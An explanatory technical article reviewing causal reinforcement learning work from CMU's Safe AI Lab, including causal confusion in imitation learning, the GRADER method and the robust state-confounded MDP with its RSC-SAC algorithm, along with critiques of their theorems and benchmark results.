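# Causal reinforcement learning for robustness and generalization at CMU's Safe AI Lab

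## Why agents that learn correlations fail, and what a causal model adds

The CMU Safe AI Lab, led by Ding Zhao, an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, works on AI for settings where mistakes can have serious consequences, such as driving and healthcare. Part of its work is on causal reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. An ordinary agent learns whatever regularities help it earn reward in training, including some that hold only in training. The lab tries to build agents that learn, or at least account for, which variables cause which, so that they keep working when those regularities no longer hold.

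Most of this work appears in three papers. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRADER, which learns a causal graph and uses it to plan for new goals. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) addressed correlations that come from a hidden common cause by training agents for the worst case. *BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learn only from logged data.

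The interest in causes began earlier, with the testing of self-driving cars. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Wenhao Ding, then a doctoral student in the lab, worked on generating them in simulation. *CausalAF* (2021) used cause-and-effect relations among road users to steer the generator, but it needed a causal diagram as an input. Ding's *Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy* (2023) describes the 2022 paper as the next step, in which an algorithm finds the diagram from data. Ding has since left the university. Nvidia's staff page for Ding lists a 2024 doctorate and a post as research scientist in the company's autonomous vehicle group. Its page for Haohong Lin, lead author of the 2024 paper, lists Lin as a research intern in the same group and a PhD candidate under Zhao.

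### States, actions and shifts

All three papers start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, which for a car might be a list of positions, speeds and light levels. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't change this probability. A transition model is a learned estimate of P.

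A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected total reward from that state onward if the agent follows the policy. The goal of training is to find a policy with high value.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent is trained in and those it is tested or used in. It can come from the environment, as when a car trained in a sunny city has to drive in snow. The agent can also cause it, because its actions determine which states it reaches. A policy that makes slightly different choices from the ones in its training data soon reaches states that the data hardly covered.

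### The brake light

The best-known example of this failure comes from imitation learning, where a network learns to copy a human expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A gets images of the windshield and dashboard, and network B gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives properly on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light coincides almost perfectly with braking in the recordings, A learns to brake when the light is on. Once A is driving, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and nothing triggers A to brake.

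Oddly, the driver in this case did worse with more information. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network given the previous action was better at predicting held-out expert moves but scored lower when it played.

They also cited earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's recent positions as an input. The policy with the history fitted held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse. It covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spread on the collision counts is wide, 5.7 and 2.6, so the distance figures and the agreement with other driving studies are stronger evidence. Testing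 on held-out data from the same source cannot catch this fault, because the misleading correlation holds there too.

All this dates from 2019, and driving systems have changed a great deal since. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning in text, and then plans a path. Its developers trained it on "Chain of Causation" examples, which link evidence in the scene to a driving decision. Cercola, Luo and colleagues tested a later version, Alpamayo-1.5, in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), using simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane. They found that 58.1% of its sampled plans entered the space the obstacle occupied. In 24 simulated drives where only braking could avoid a stopped car, the model slowed by about 2 meters per second and hit the car in 13.

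A linear classifier could detect the obstacle in the network's internal representation almost without error, but the planned speed mostly followed the car's own past speed. Removing the record of past speed changed the plan's forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

Cercola and colleagues call this a "perception–action binding gap" and do not use the term causal confusion. I think the failure closely resembles the one reported in 2019, but it is unproven that causal confusion is the cause.

 

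They worked with a frozen model and did not compare it with one trained without the speed record, the comparison that exposed the fault in the video-game drivers. Every hazard in their tests was simulated.

Robot arms show the problem more clearly. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose robot policy on examples of one instruction filmed from one camera angle and examples of a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction from the first angle, the robot carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to respond to the camera angle and ignore the words. Fixing such shortcuts does not always require a causal model. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot pulled books off a shelf with the wrong motion because the background color had appeared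 with that motion in its training examples. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers found the examples responsible and rebalanced the data.

### Seeing a variable and setting it

The brake-light network predicted well and acted badly, and a structural causal model (SCM) makes the difference between those two exact. An SCM gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

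X_j = f_j(direct causes of X_j, U_j)

The noise terms U_j are independent of one another. The causal graph represents the functions as a diagram, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

Take three yes-or-no variables: H, whether there is a hazard on the road; L, whether the brake light is on; and A, whether the human driver brakes now. The hazard affects both of the others, and neither of those affects the other:

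H → L and H → A

H is then a confounder, a common cause that makes L and A correlate. Their correlation is spurious, meaning that neither variable causes the other. (Strictly, the hazard causes a press of the pedal a moment earlier, which lights the lamp, but the graph combines these steps into one arrow.) *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the case this way, while de Haan and colleagues treated the previous state and action as the common cause.

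In an invented sample of 1,000 moments of driving, 200 have a hazard. The light is on in 180 of those 200 and in 20 of the 800 clear moments. The driver brakes in 95% of hazardous moments and 5% of clear ones, whether or not the light is on.

Someone who only watches sees the light on in 200 moments. The driver brakes in 171 of the 180 hazardous ones and 1 of the 20 clear ones, for a total of 172 out of 200, or 86%. Now suppose a mechanic wires the light to stay on. The hazards are unchanged, and the driver brakes in 190 of the 200 hazardous moments and 40 of the 800 clear ones, for a total of 230 out of 1,000, or 23%.

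| Brake light | Driver brakes, when an observer sees the light in this position | Driver brakes, when a mechanic fixes the light in this position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On | 86% | 23% |
| Off | 7% | 23% |

The mechanic's act is an intervention. The first column is P(A | L) and the second is P(A | do(L)). Computing the second means deleting every arrow that points into L, setting L by hand, and leaving all the other functions unchanged. In the first column, the light looks like an excellent guide to braking, but the second shows that it has no effect on braking.

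A network that copies the driver learns the first column. When the network drives, its own pedal presses control the light, so the old link between hazard and light is gone. De Haan and colleagues treat any shift in the state as an intervention and prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy needs the correct causal graph to predict the expert's action after such interventions. The main benefit of a causal model is that it separates the relations that should survive a change from those that might not.

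A policy that ignores the light loses some accuracy for as long as conditions stay the same. If the camera showed every hazard perfectly, the light would add nothing, because L and A are independent once H is known. But real vision is imperfect, so the light improves predictions on the recordings.

### What an acting agent can find out

Different graphs can produce the same correlations, so observation alone generally cannot determine which graph is right, but experiments can. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act under every guess about which state variables the expert responds to (with n variables there are 2^n guesses). They then tested the guesses, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the guesses disagreed, or by running the policies and comparing their total reward. In two simple control tasks, the second method found the true causes within tens of trial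 runs.

It worked less well when they scrambled the inputs so that each number mixed several variables. A causal graph needs separate variables, which a camera image does not provide. The lab's 2022 paper also assumes that states and actions split into distinct components.

When a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, its policy chooses each action from the state it observes, so no unseen factor can influence both the action and what follows. How often s′ follows a in state s therefore estimates the effect of setting a. This may not hold for logged data, because the human who chose the action may have reacted to something missing from the log. BECAUSE addresses this problem, among others.

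Even an agent that can act may not reach the situations it needs to learn from. If it moves at random, it may never pick up a block, and so never learn what depends on holding one. Ding and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that random actions in long tasks usually yield too little data to find the causal graph, so the agent has to get better at the task to run the informative experiments.

The other gap concerns variables that the agent cannot set. Ding and colleagues open the 2023 paper with the example of a car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic are correlated because the sun and daily human activity, which the car does not observe directly, lie behind both, not because daylight causes traffic. If the pattern has no exceptions in training, the agent can try every pedal position at noon and at midnight and still never meet a crowded road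 in the dark. Its interventions cut the causal arrows into its own actions but leave those from the hidden cause to brightness and traffic intact. A policy that drives cautiously whenever it is bright therefore earns as much reward in training as one that drives cautiously whenever there are many cars. If a special event later fills the streets at night, the policy that relies on brightness drives too fast.

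The 2022 paper assumes that the agent measures every common cause of the variables it observes, which rules this situation out. The 2023 paper drops that assumption and focuses on hidden common causes.

### Generalization and robustness

The two papers also aim at different kinds of success. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey from the lab, distinguishes generalization from robustness. Generalization means doing well on tasks that were not in training, such as a new goal or a new combination of familiar parts. In the 2022 paper, training goals come from one distribution, p_train(g), and test goals from another, p_test(g), and the agent is scored on how often it succeeds on the test goals.

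Robustness means keeping up performance in the worst of a set of conditions. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, the collection of environments that might turn up, and looks for the policy whose worst result across the set is best:

max over π, min over U in the set, of J(π, U)

Here J(π, U) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment U. If the set of environments is too small, it misses the change that actually occurs, but an overly large set makes the policy guard against changes that never happen and perform worse in ordinary conditions.

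A policy can have one property without the other. Suppose one driving policy completes 90% of its trips by day and 40% at night, and a second completes 70% and 65%. If four trips in five are by day, the first policy has the better average, 80% against 69%, but the second has the better worst case, 65% against 40%. The relevant score is the average for GRADER and the worst case for the 2023 method. Xu and colleagues list safety as a third property, defined by limits on harmful outcomes such as crashes. A policy that scores well on either of the other two is not necessarily safe.

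## Reaching new goals by discovering a causal graph: GRADER (2022)

GRADER, short for "Generalizing by Discovering", is a method for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to reach many goals and takes the current goal as an input. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem of generalizing to new goals with a robot that stacks blocks. In training, every hexagon is pink and every box is blue. The test goals swap the colors or require a taller stack than any in training. A robot that has learned to tell shapes apart by color fails when the colors are swapped. The hope is that a robot can cope with both changes if it has the right causal graph, which shows which action changes which property of the stack.

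### An objective with a graph inside it

Ding and colleagues ask which actions the agent would have taken if it had reached the goal, whereas the usual approach looks for the actions that earn the most reward. Training aims to maximize log p(τ | s*), where τ is a trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions) and s* is the event that the last state equals the goal.

The causal graph G enters as a hidden variable. The agent doesn't know which graph is right, so the probability of a trajectory is an average over all of them, weighted by a prior p(G). That average is usually too large to compute, since a system with only 12 possible arrows already has 4,096 graphs. The standard way out is to introduce q(G | τ), a guess at the graph from the data, and to use the fact that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs:

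log p(τ | s*) ≥ E_q[log p(τ | G, s*)] − KL(q(G | τ) ‖ p(G))

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the prior. Increasing the bound raises the minimum possible value of the left-hand side.

A trajectory alternates between the agent's choices and the environment's responses, so the first term splits in two. Leaving out constants, the objective has three parts:

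- **Transition model:** the sum over time of log p(s′ | s, a, G), which is high when the model predicts each next state well.
- **Policy:** the sum over time of log π(a | s, s*, G), which is high when the policy favors the actions that lead to the goal.
- **Graph penalty:** the KL term, with a minus sign.

Suppose the prior gives every arrow the same probability ε of existing, independently of the others, and q puts all its probability on a single graph. The KL term is then a constant plus a penalty of log((1 − ε)/ε) for each arrow in that graph. If ε is 0.1, the penalty is log 9, or about 2.2, so an extra arrow improves the objective only if it makes the observed trajectory more than nine times as probable. If ε is 0.5, the penalty is zero.

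### Finding the graph and planning with it

GRADER's graph has two layers. One holds the M state variables and N action variables at the current step, and the other holds the M state variables at the next step. Every arrow runs from the current step to the next, so its direction is already known, which removes much of the ambiguity that makes causal graphs hard to learn from observation. GRADER only has to determine whether each current variable affects each state variable one step later. That gives M(M + N) yes-or-no questions, or 12 with three state variables and one action variable.

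GRADER uses a statistical test of independence to decide whether to draw each arrow. For discrete variables, it uses Pearson's chi-square test, which compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were unrelated. The test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large. If the p-value is below a threshold η, set to 0.01 in all the experiments, GRADER draws the arrow. For continuous variables, the test checks whether decision trees make better predictions with the candidate cause than without it.

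The charge of 2.2 per arrow thus belongs to the derivation and not to the running program, where the threshold keeps the graph sparse. (The main text has the threshold backwards. It states that a larger η gives fewer arrows, but under the procedure in the appendix it gives more.)

GRADER then predicts each state variable with a separate small neural network, whose inputs are that variable's direct causes in the graph. The networks are gated recurrent units (GRUs), which can accept any number of inputs because they process them one at a time. Each network starts with the variable's own current value, then processes the other causes.

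GRADER plans by random shooting and has no separate policy network. In the driving task described below, it draws 1,000 random 20-step action sequences, runs them through the learned model, and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The agent takes only the first action of that sequence, then plans again from the new state. In Ding and colleagues' training loop, the agent samples a practice goal, acts, stores what happened, reruns the tests on all the stored data, and retrains the predictors.

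### What the tests take for granted

To recover the true graph, GRADER needs separate state and action variables and no unmeasured common causes. The data must also be faithful to the graph, meaning that variables look independent only where the graph implies it. Faithfulness fails if, for example, two influences cancel exactly.

Even then, the chi-square test in the appendix has a weakness, because it compares two variables without holding the others fixed. Suppose hexagons are usually pink in the stored data. The current color will then correlate with the next shape, even if only the current shape affects it, and a pairwise test will add a false arrow from color to shape. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (CDL) that a single test per arrow is enough under similar assumptions, but their test holds the action and all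 the other current variables fixed. The proof that GRADER finds a unique graph also assumes a perfect conditional test. GRADER takes some random actions, which should weaken accidental correlations, but they don't remove the need to hold the other variables fixed.

GRADER also assumes that one graph holds at every time step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, give the example of a door that opens when pushed only if it is unlocked. Ding and colleagues chose the single graph deliberately. With a single graph, the arrow from push to door is always present, and the predictor must learn that pushing a locked door does nothing. This can work, but every predictor must take all the inputs that ever matter to its prediction.

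Zhao and colleagues compared GRADER with their own method, which learns several graphs, in a simulated chemistry task whose causal graph changes with the state. When they corrupted two of the variables, GRADER predicted 37.9% of outcomes correctly and their method predicted 63.2%. With six corrupted variables, the figures were 45.7% and 50.0%, a difference within the spread of the results.

### The claimed cycle

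The 2022 paper describes a virtuous cycle and offers a lemma for each step. A better graph gives a better transition model, which gives better plans. Better plans bring the agent nearer to its goals, where it collects more informative data, and the tests then find a better graph.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from graph to model. The lemma states that a graph closer to the truth gives the observed transitions a likelihood at least as high, but its proof relies on Definition 6 in the appendix, which assumes that no set of inputs fits better than the true causes. That assumption is reasonable when the alternative leaves out a real cause, but much less helpful when it has extra inputs. With ample training data, a flexible network can learn to ignore an irrelevant input and fit just as well, and on a limited sample it may even fit better by exploiting coincidences. Likelihood on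 the training data therefore doesn't clearly favor the true graph over one with every possible arrow.

Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* by subtracting a penalty for each arrow from the likelihood. Their proof that the best-scoring graph is the true one requires this penalty to be positive. The main reason to leave out extra arrows is that they do damage when conditions change, a case the GRADER lemma does not cover.

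The link from model to policy is sound but loose. If the model's transition probabilities are off by at most ε_m, the value lost by planning with it is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × ε_m

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much a reward counts for each step of delay. Take an error of 0.01. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a maximum possible value of 10, which is a useful guarantee. With γ at 0.99, it is at most 99 out of 100, which rules out almost nothing. The experiments use 0.99. Actual losses may be far smaller, since this is a worst case over an infinite future and the planner looks only 5 to 20 steps ahead, but the bound can't be the reason to expect good performance.

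For the rest of the cycle, the paper shows that an agent with a high enough value must visit states distributed much like its goals. Once the visited states cover the goals, the expected number of wrong arrows is at most one less than the number of state variables, which still allows nine wrong arrows for ten variables.

The final theorem combines these results to bound the gap between the objective GRADER reaches and the ideal one. Its proof assumes that the best policy can reach the goal in one step, while the tasks allow between 5 and 30 steps. More importantly, the theorem doesn't connect the practice goals with the test goals, so the evidence that GRADER generalizes has to come from the experiments.

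### Stack, Unlock and Crash

Ding and colleagues built three environments to test GRADER because, they argued, common benchmarks do not require causal reasoning. The agent receives the true state variables, not images. Each environment has three settings: I, where the test goals resemble the training goals; S, where a correlation present in training disappears at test time; and C, where the test combines more of the familiar parts than training did.

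In Stack, the agent builds a pile of objects with given shapes and colors. Setting S removes the link between shape and color, and setting C raises the maximum pile size from two objects to five.

Unlock takes place on a grid, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. In setting S, the key and the door are always in the same row during training but can be anywhere during testing. Setting C has two doors instead of one.

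In Crash, the agent's goal is to cause a collision between a pedestrian and a self-driving car, so a high score means many collisions. The task resembles the lab's earlier work on generating dangerous traffic for safety tests. The agent controls the pedestrian and three other cars. The self-driving car brakes for any obstacle it detects, so the agent can't cause a collision just by sending the pedestrian straight into the road. It has to use one of the other cars to block the self-driving car's view. In setting S, the starting distance between the self-driving car and the pedestrian is fixed in training but varies in the test. Setting C adds a second pedestrian.

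The table gives average test scores for GRADER, for the best of six competing methods, and for three altered versions of GRADER. "All arrows" connects everything to everything, "random data" uses data from an agent that acts at random, and "score-based" gradually adjusts the graph to improve its fit instead of using independence tests.

| Task | GRADER | Best competitor | All arrows | Random data | Score-based |
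| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack-I | 95.6 | 97.2 (PETS) | 92.9 | 96.8 | 92.7 |
| Stack-S | 97.6 | 88.8 (TICSA) | 86.0 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Stack-C | 93.7 | 76.2 (TICSA) | 75.7 | 81.4 | 73.9 |
| Unlock-I | 64.2 | 67.1 (ICIL) | 63.8 | 13.8 | 44.9 |
| Unlock-S | 61.4 | 33.6 (TICSA) | 18.3 | 13.9 | 23.1 |
| Unlock-C | 82.1 | 53.6 (ICIL) | 53.7 | 11.7 | 36.2 |
| Crash-I | 91.5 | 68.9 (TICSA) | 69.8 | 13.1 | 42.3 |
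| Crash-S | 84.3 | 56.8 (TICSA) | 52.6 | 30.2 | 53.4 |
| Crash-C | 84.7 | 37.1 (PETS) | 42.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

PETS plans with a group of predictive models and no causal graph. TICSA learns a causal graph along with its model, and ICIL looks for features that stay the same across training environments.

GRADER leads in all six settings with changed goals, mostly by much more than the spread between runs. With unchanged goals, it has a clear lead only in Crash. According to the paper, GRADER wins everywhere except Stack-I, but it also trails ICIL on Unlock-I, 64.2 to 67.1. That difference is well within the spread, so the fairest reading is a tie. Oddly, GRADER does better with two doors than with the single door it trained on, which the paper does not explain.

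The comparison with "all arrows" is the best evidence in the paper, because only the graph differs while the predictors and planner stay the same. GRADER and the all-arrows version tie on Unlock-I. When the key and door no longer share a row, the all-arrows version drops to 18.3 while GRADER stays at 61.4. This is what one would expect if the graph helps when a correlation breaks and adds little otherwise. Ding and colleagues also ran tests on Unlock-S with the graph fixed at several points between their best one and the full one, and the reward rose as the graph became more accurate.

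The right graph is not enough by itself, though. Another competing method, ICIN, learns by imitating an expert and had access to the true graph, but it scored only about 32 in every Unlock setting.

Random data does little harm in Stack, except with taller piles, because the true graph has only seven nodes and random actions reveal it. In Unlock, random actions seldom bring the key to the door, and the score falls to 13.8 even when the goals don't change. This supports the claim that the agent must get better at the task to find the graph. However, some of the drop may come from predictors trained on the same poor data rather than from the graph. The score-based version was weaker in all nine settings and often erratic, with a standard deviation of 28 points on Unlock-I.

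### Chemistry and outside tests

A fourth environment, Chemistry, is an existing benchmark for causal discovery. It has ten colored nodes, and a hidden graph determines how changing one node's color affects the others. The agent changes one node per step and tries to match a target pattern. Because the true graph is known, researchers can count the wrong arrows in the graph the agent learns.

| Shape of the true graph | Wrong arrows, GRADER | Wrong arrows, score-based |
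| --- | --- | --- |
| Collider | 3.7 | 15.4 |
| Chain | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Jungle | 7.0 | 13.8 |
| Full | 2.4 | 11.0 |

GRADER makes far fewer errors but does not, on average, recover the exact graph. In the Jungle case, about 14% of the arrows it drew were false, while it missed only 4% of the real ones. A test without conditioning would tend to produce this excess of false arrows, though the paper does not investigate the cause.

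GRADER also matched the target colors more often than its competitors in most cases. After training on targets in which all nodes had the same color, it succeeded on 82% to 96% of random targets. On the Collider graph, ICIL (97.0%) and TICSA (96.6%) did slightly better than GRADER (95.8%). Those tests used five-node graphs, so the results aren't comparable with the ten-node ones.

Other groups have since used GRADER as a baseline for their own methods. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) reports that GRADER did better than the newer method on the Full chemistry graph but worse overall across three chemistry graphs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *DSAP* (2026), found that GRADER got at least 97.7% of the arrows right in a smaller version of Chemistry but only 82.3% in simulated robot manipulation. In manipulation, CDL got 89.9% right, and their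 own method, which fits the graph by gradient descent, got 93.7%.

The success rates in the same study are more favorable to GRADER. When the researchers changed the shape and color of the blocks in a stacking task and added a distracting block, GRADER succeeded 86.9% of the time, close to the 89.9% of their new method and well above CDL's 59.9%. On a separate matching task, GRADER succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for CDL and 85.4% for the new method. Researchers have an incentive to make baselines look weak, so GRADER's strong stacking result is probably more trustworthy than its poor matching result.

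### Scale and the need for ready-made variables

Ding and colleagues name two main limits. One is that finding an explicit graph scales poorly with the number of variables. Ten state variables and ten action variables require 200 tests, while 100 state variables and ten action variables require 11,000. They argue that the computing time is tolerable for small problems, but errors also accumulate with more tests. At a threshold of 0.01, even a perfectly calibrated test draws about one in a hundred absent arrows by chance, which comes to roughly 110 false arrows in a sparse graph with 11,000 possible ones.

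The other limit is that GRADER needs a state already divided into meaningful variables, such as the position of the key and the status of the door. Ding and colleagues leave that step to existing abstraction methods. Four years later, Wang, Zhao and colleagues still called the same assumption the main limitation of their own method, and suggested that models trained on both images and language might eventually divide the state into variables.

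## Guarding against a hidden common cause: "Seeing Is Not Believing" (2023)

GRADER's assumptions rule out hidden common causes, such as the human activity that makes traffic heavy by day and light at night. "Seeing Is Not Believing" (2023) is about training agents to cope with them.

If designers control the simulator and know that brightness and traffic are linked, they can vary the two independently during training. Other methods look for what stays the same across several training environments. Ding and colleagues address cases where neither approach is possible, because nobody knows which variables to vary and every training environment has the same pattern. They propose a new definition of robustness, the robust state-confounded MDP (RSC-MDP), and a training algorithm, RSC-SAC, which is less closely connected to the definition than the names suggest.

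### Two kinds of uncertainty set

An ordinary robust MDP starts from the transition probabilities of the training environment, P⁰(s′ | s, a). For each state and action, it allows every distribution within a radius σ of the original:

U(s, a) = {P : distance(P, P⁰(· | s, a)) ≤ σ}

A common distance is total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst case can be pictured as an opponent who picks the most damaging member of the set. With σ at 0.1, the opponent can move 10% of the probability from the usual next states to any others. The robust policy is the one that earns the most reward against this opponent.

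The opponent chooses separately for each state and action, which makes the problem much easier to solve. This is still the usual assumption. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines robust MDPs this way, and *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption to keep its problem tractable.

Such a set doesn't distinguish plausible changes from implausible ones. Suppose a car turns at night onto a street that was always empty in training. To allow for a 60% chance of crowds, σ must be at least 0.6. But a set that large also allows a 60% chance that a parked car jumps into the lane, and a policy that guards against that would hardly move the car. With a smaller σ, the policy isn't prepared for the crowds.

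An RSC-MDP adds a hidden variable c, the confounder, drawn at each step from a distribution P^c. Each state variable i then has its own transition rule:

next value of variable i ~ P^i(· | s, a, c)

The reward depends only on the state and action. The uncertainty set is now a ball around the distribution of the confounder, {P : distance(P, P^c) ≤ σ}, while the rules P^i stay fixed. The opponent can make nighttime crowds common, which changes everything that depends on crowds, but it can't make parked cars jump, because no level of human activity does that. The set is therefore wide in some directions and narrow in others, which is what Ding and colleagues mean by "structured".

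This helps only if the rules are correct for values of c that were rare or absent in training. An algorithm therefore needs a way to obtain such rules, which a definition can take as given.

The idea of linking transitions through shared factors predates the RSC-MDP paper. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément called separate uncertainty sets "quite conservative" and made all the transition probabilities depend on a few underlying factors. In *Robust Situational Reinforcement Learning in Face of Context Disturbances* (2023), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues limited the uncertainty to variables that the agent can't affect, such as the speed of the car ahead. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) builds a separate uncertainty set for each component of the state.

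The distinctive feature of an RSC-MDP is a hidden common cause of several state variables. RSC-MDPs belong to a wider family, MDPs with unobserved confounders, in which hidden variables can also influence the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this family. Lin and colleagues later noted that the 2023 version models only some of the possible confounders, which matters for logged data.

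### Theorem 2 and its four states

Theorem 2 is the main argument for the new definition. It states that in some RSC-MDPs, the best policy beats the ordinary robust policy by at least T/8 in the worst case, where T is the number of time steps. The proof constructs one such RSC-MDP.

The state is a pair of binary digits, so there are four states. The agent starts in [0,0] and chooses action 0 or action 1. The confounder then sets the first digit of the next state, and the action sets the second. After that, the state doesn't change. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in [0,0] and [1,1] and 0 in the other two, so its action should match the confounder, which it can't observe. In training, the confounder is always 0, so action 0 is always right.

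Let p be the probability that the agent chooses action 0, and q the probability that the confounder is 1. The expected total reward is

1 + (T − 1)[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The opponent can set q anywhere from 0 to σ. If p is at least 1/2, a higher q lowers the reward, so the worst case is q = σ:

1 + (T − 1)[p + σ(1 − 2p)]

If p is below 1/2, the worst case is q = 0 and the total is 1 + (T − 1)p, which is always less than a fair coin flip would earn. With T = 9 and σ = 0.75, the totals are:

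| Policy | Training conditions (q = 0) | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always action 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Fair coin flip | 5 | 5 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy for the RSC-MDP is to choose between actions 0 and 1 by coin flip. The ordinary robust agent always chooses action 0, because its opponent alters the outcome of each action separately. The opponent can make action 0 worse without making action 1 any better, and action 1 already leads to a worthless state. In the RSC-MDP, one confounder governs both actions, so any change that makes action 0 worse also makes action 1 better, which protects an agent that mixes the two.

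*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. One unknown parameter determines which of two actions leads to the good state, and the best fixed policy is again to choose each action with equal probability.

The theorem is correct for most settings but proves less than it might seem to. It concerns one constructed case and compares the two policies by their worst-case performance in the RSC-MDP, where the policy optimized for that worst case cannot score lower. That policy does better by hedging, which loses 4 of the 9 points if conditions stay as they were in training. If σ is 1/2 or less, the gap disappears, because always choosing action 0 is then optimal for the RSC-MDP too.

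The theorem covers every radius for the ordinary robust agent, but it also has a problem at a radius of 1. At that radius, the opponent can make both actions worthless, so the agent is indifferent between them. The proof has the agent choose action 0, but if it flipped a coin instead, there would be no gap.

The example in the proof contains no spurious correlation, because the confounder never varies in training. The agent fails because this hidden factor takes a new value. This failure is related to the traffic problem but simpler. The agent must act without observing the hidden factor, whereas a car can detect whether the street is busy before it chooses a speed.

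The definition also lets the confounder's distribution change at every step, so the agent can't rely on what it has just learned. Human activity, however, usually lasts for hours. Grand-Clément's example, in which the unknown parameter stays fixed and the agent repeatedly faces the same choice, shows how much learning from earlier steps can matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin flip earns 2.37, while a policy that flips once and then sticks with whichever action proved right earns 4.29, close to the maximum of 4.74.

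Theorem 1 states that every RSC-MDP has a policy that is best from every state at every step, but its proof has a gap. By definition, the opponent picks one distribution of the confounder per time step, but the proof lets it pick a different one for each state the agent might be in. The difference matters in another of Grand-Clément's examples, where one unknown probability governs two states, and the best policy for an agent that starts in one of them is no longer best if the agent might start in either. Theorem 1 holds if the opponent can choose separately for each state, but this weakens the link between states that the confounder was supposed to provide. Theorem 2 still holds, because only one choice in one state has any effect.

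### How RSC-SAC makes its training data

Solving an RSC-MDP directly would require the confounder and the true causal graph, which the agent doesn't have. RSC-SAC instead generates examples that break the usual pattern. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of future reward from stored experience.

The agent acts and stores each transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. For each training batch, RSC-SAC picks a fraction β of the transitions and changes one randomly chosen state variable in each. It takes the new value from another stored state, the one with the highest ratio of

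(difference in the chosen variable)² / (sum of squared differences in all the other variables)

The donor is therefore very different in the chosen variable and similar in the rest. Suppose the current state has brightness 0.9 and traffic 0.8, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and RSC-SAC is changing the brightness. The batch offers three donors:

| Donor | Brightness | Traffic | Squared brightness difference | Squared traffic difference | Ratio |
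| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 49 |

The rule selects C, and the new state has brightness 0.2 and traffic 0.8, a busy street in the dark. If the batch had no exception like C, the rule would select B, and the new state would still be dark and busy. The rule can therefore produce combinations that never occurred in training.

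The stored next state and reward belong to the old state, so a learned causal model predicts new ones from the changed state and the original action. The model processes each input separately, then uses a causal graph, stored as a matrix of zeros and ones, to determine which inputs can affect which outputs. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the number of arrows in the graph. SAC then learns from a mixture of real and generated transitions.

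Ding and colleagues argue that the penalty breaks spurious correlations by forcing the model to drop unnecessary inputs. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because if two inputs predict an outcome equally well, the penalty favors keeping only one, and it may be the wrong one. In driving, the positions of other cars should predict a crash much better than brightness does, so the model will probably keep the positions.

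RSC-SAC is better described as data augmentation with a causal model than as worst-case optimization. It trains on an average over real and altered data, with no uncertainty radius or adversary, and does not estimate the confounder or its distribution. *DR-SAC* (2025), another robust version of SAC, defines its values by the worst case over a ball around the transition probabilities. Neither theorem provides a guarantee for RSC-SAC.

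Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps can also break real causal links. In a lifting task, for example, a swap could take a block's height from a moment when the gripper was holding it and copy that height into a state where the gripper is elsewhere, leaving the block in midair.

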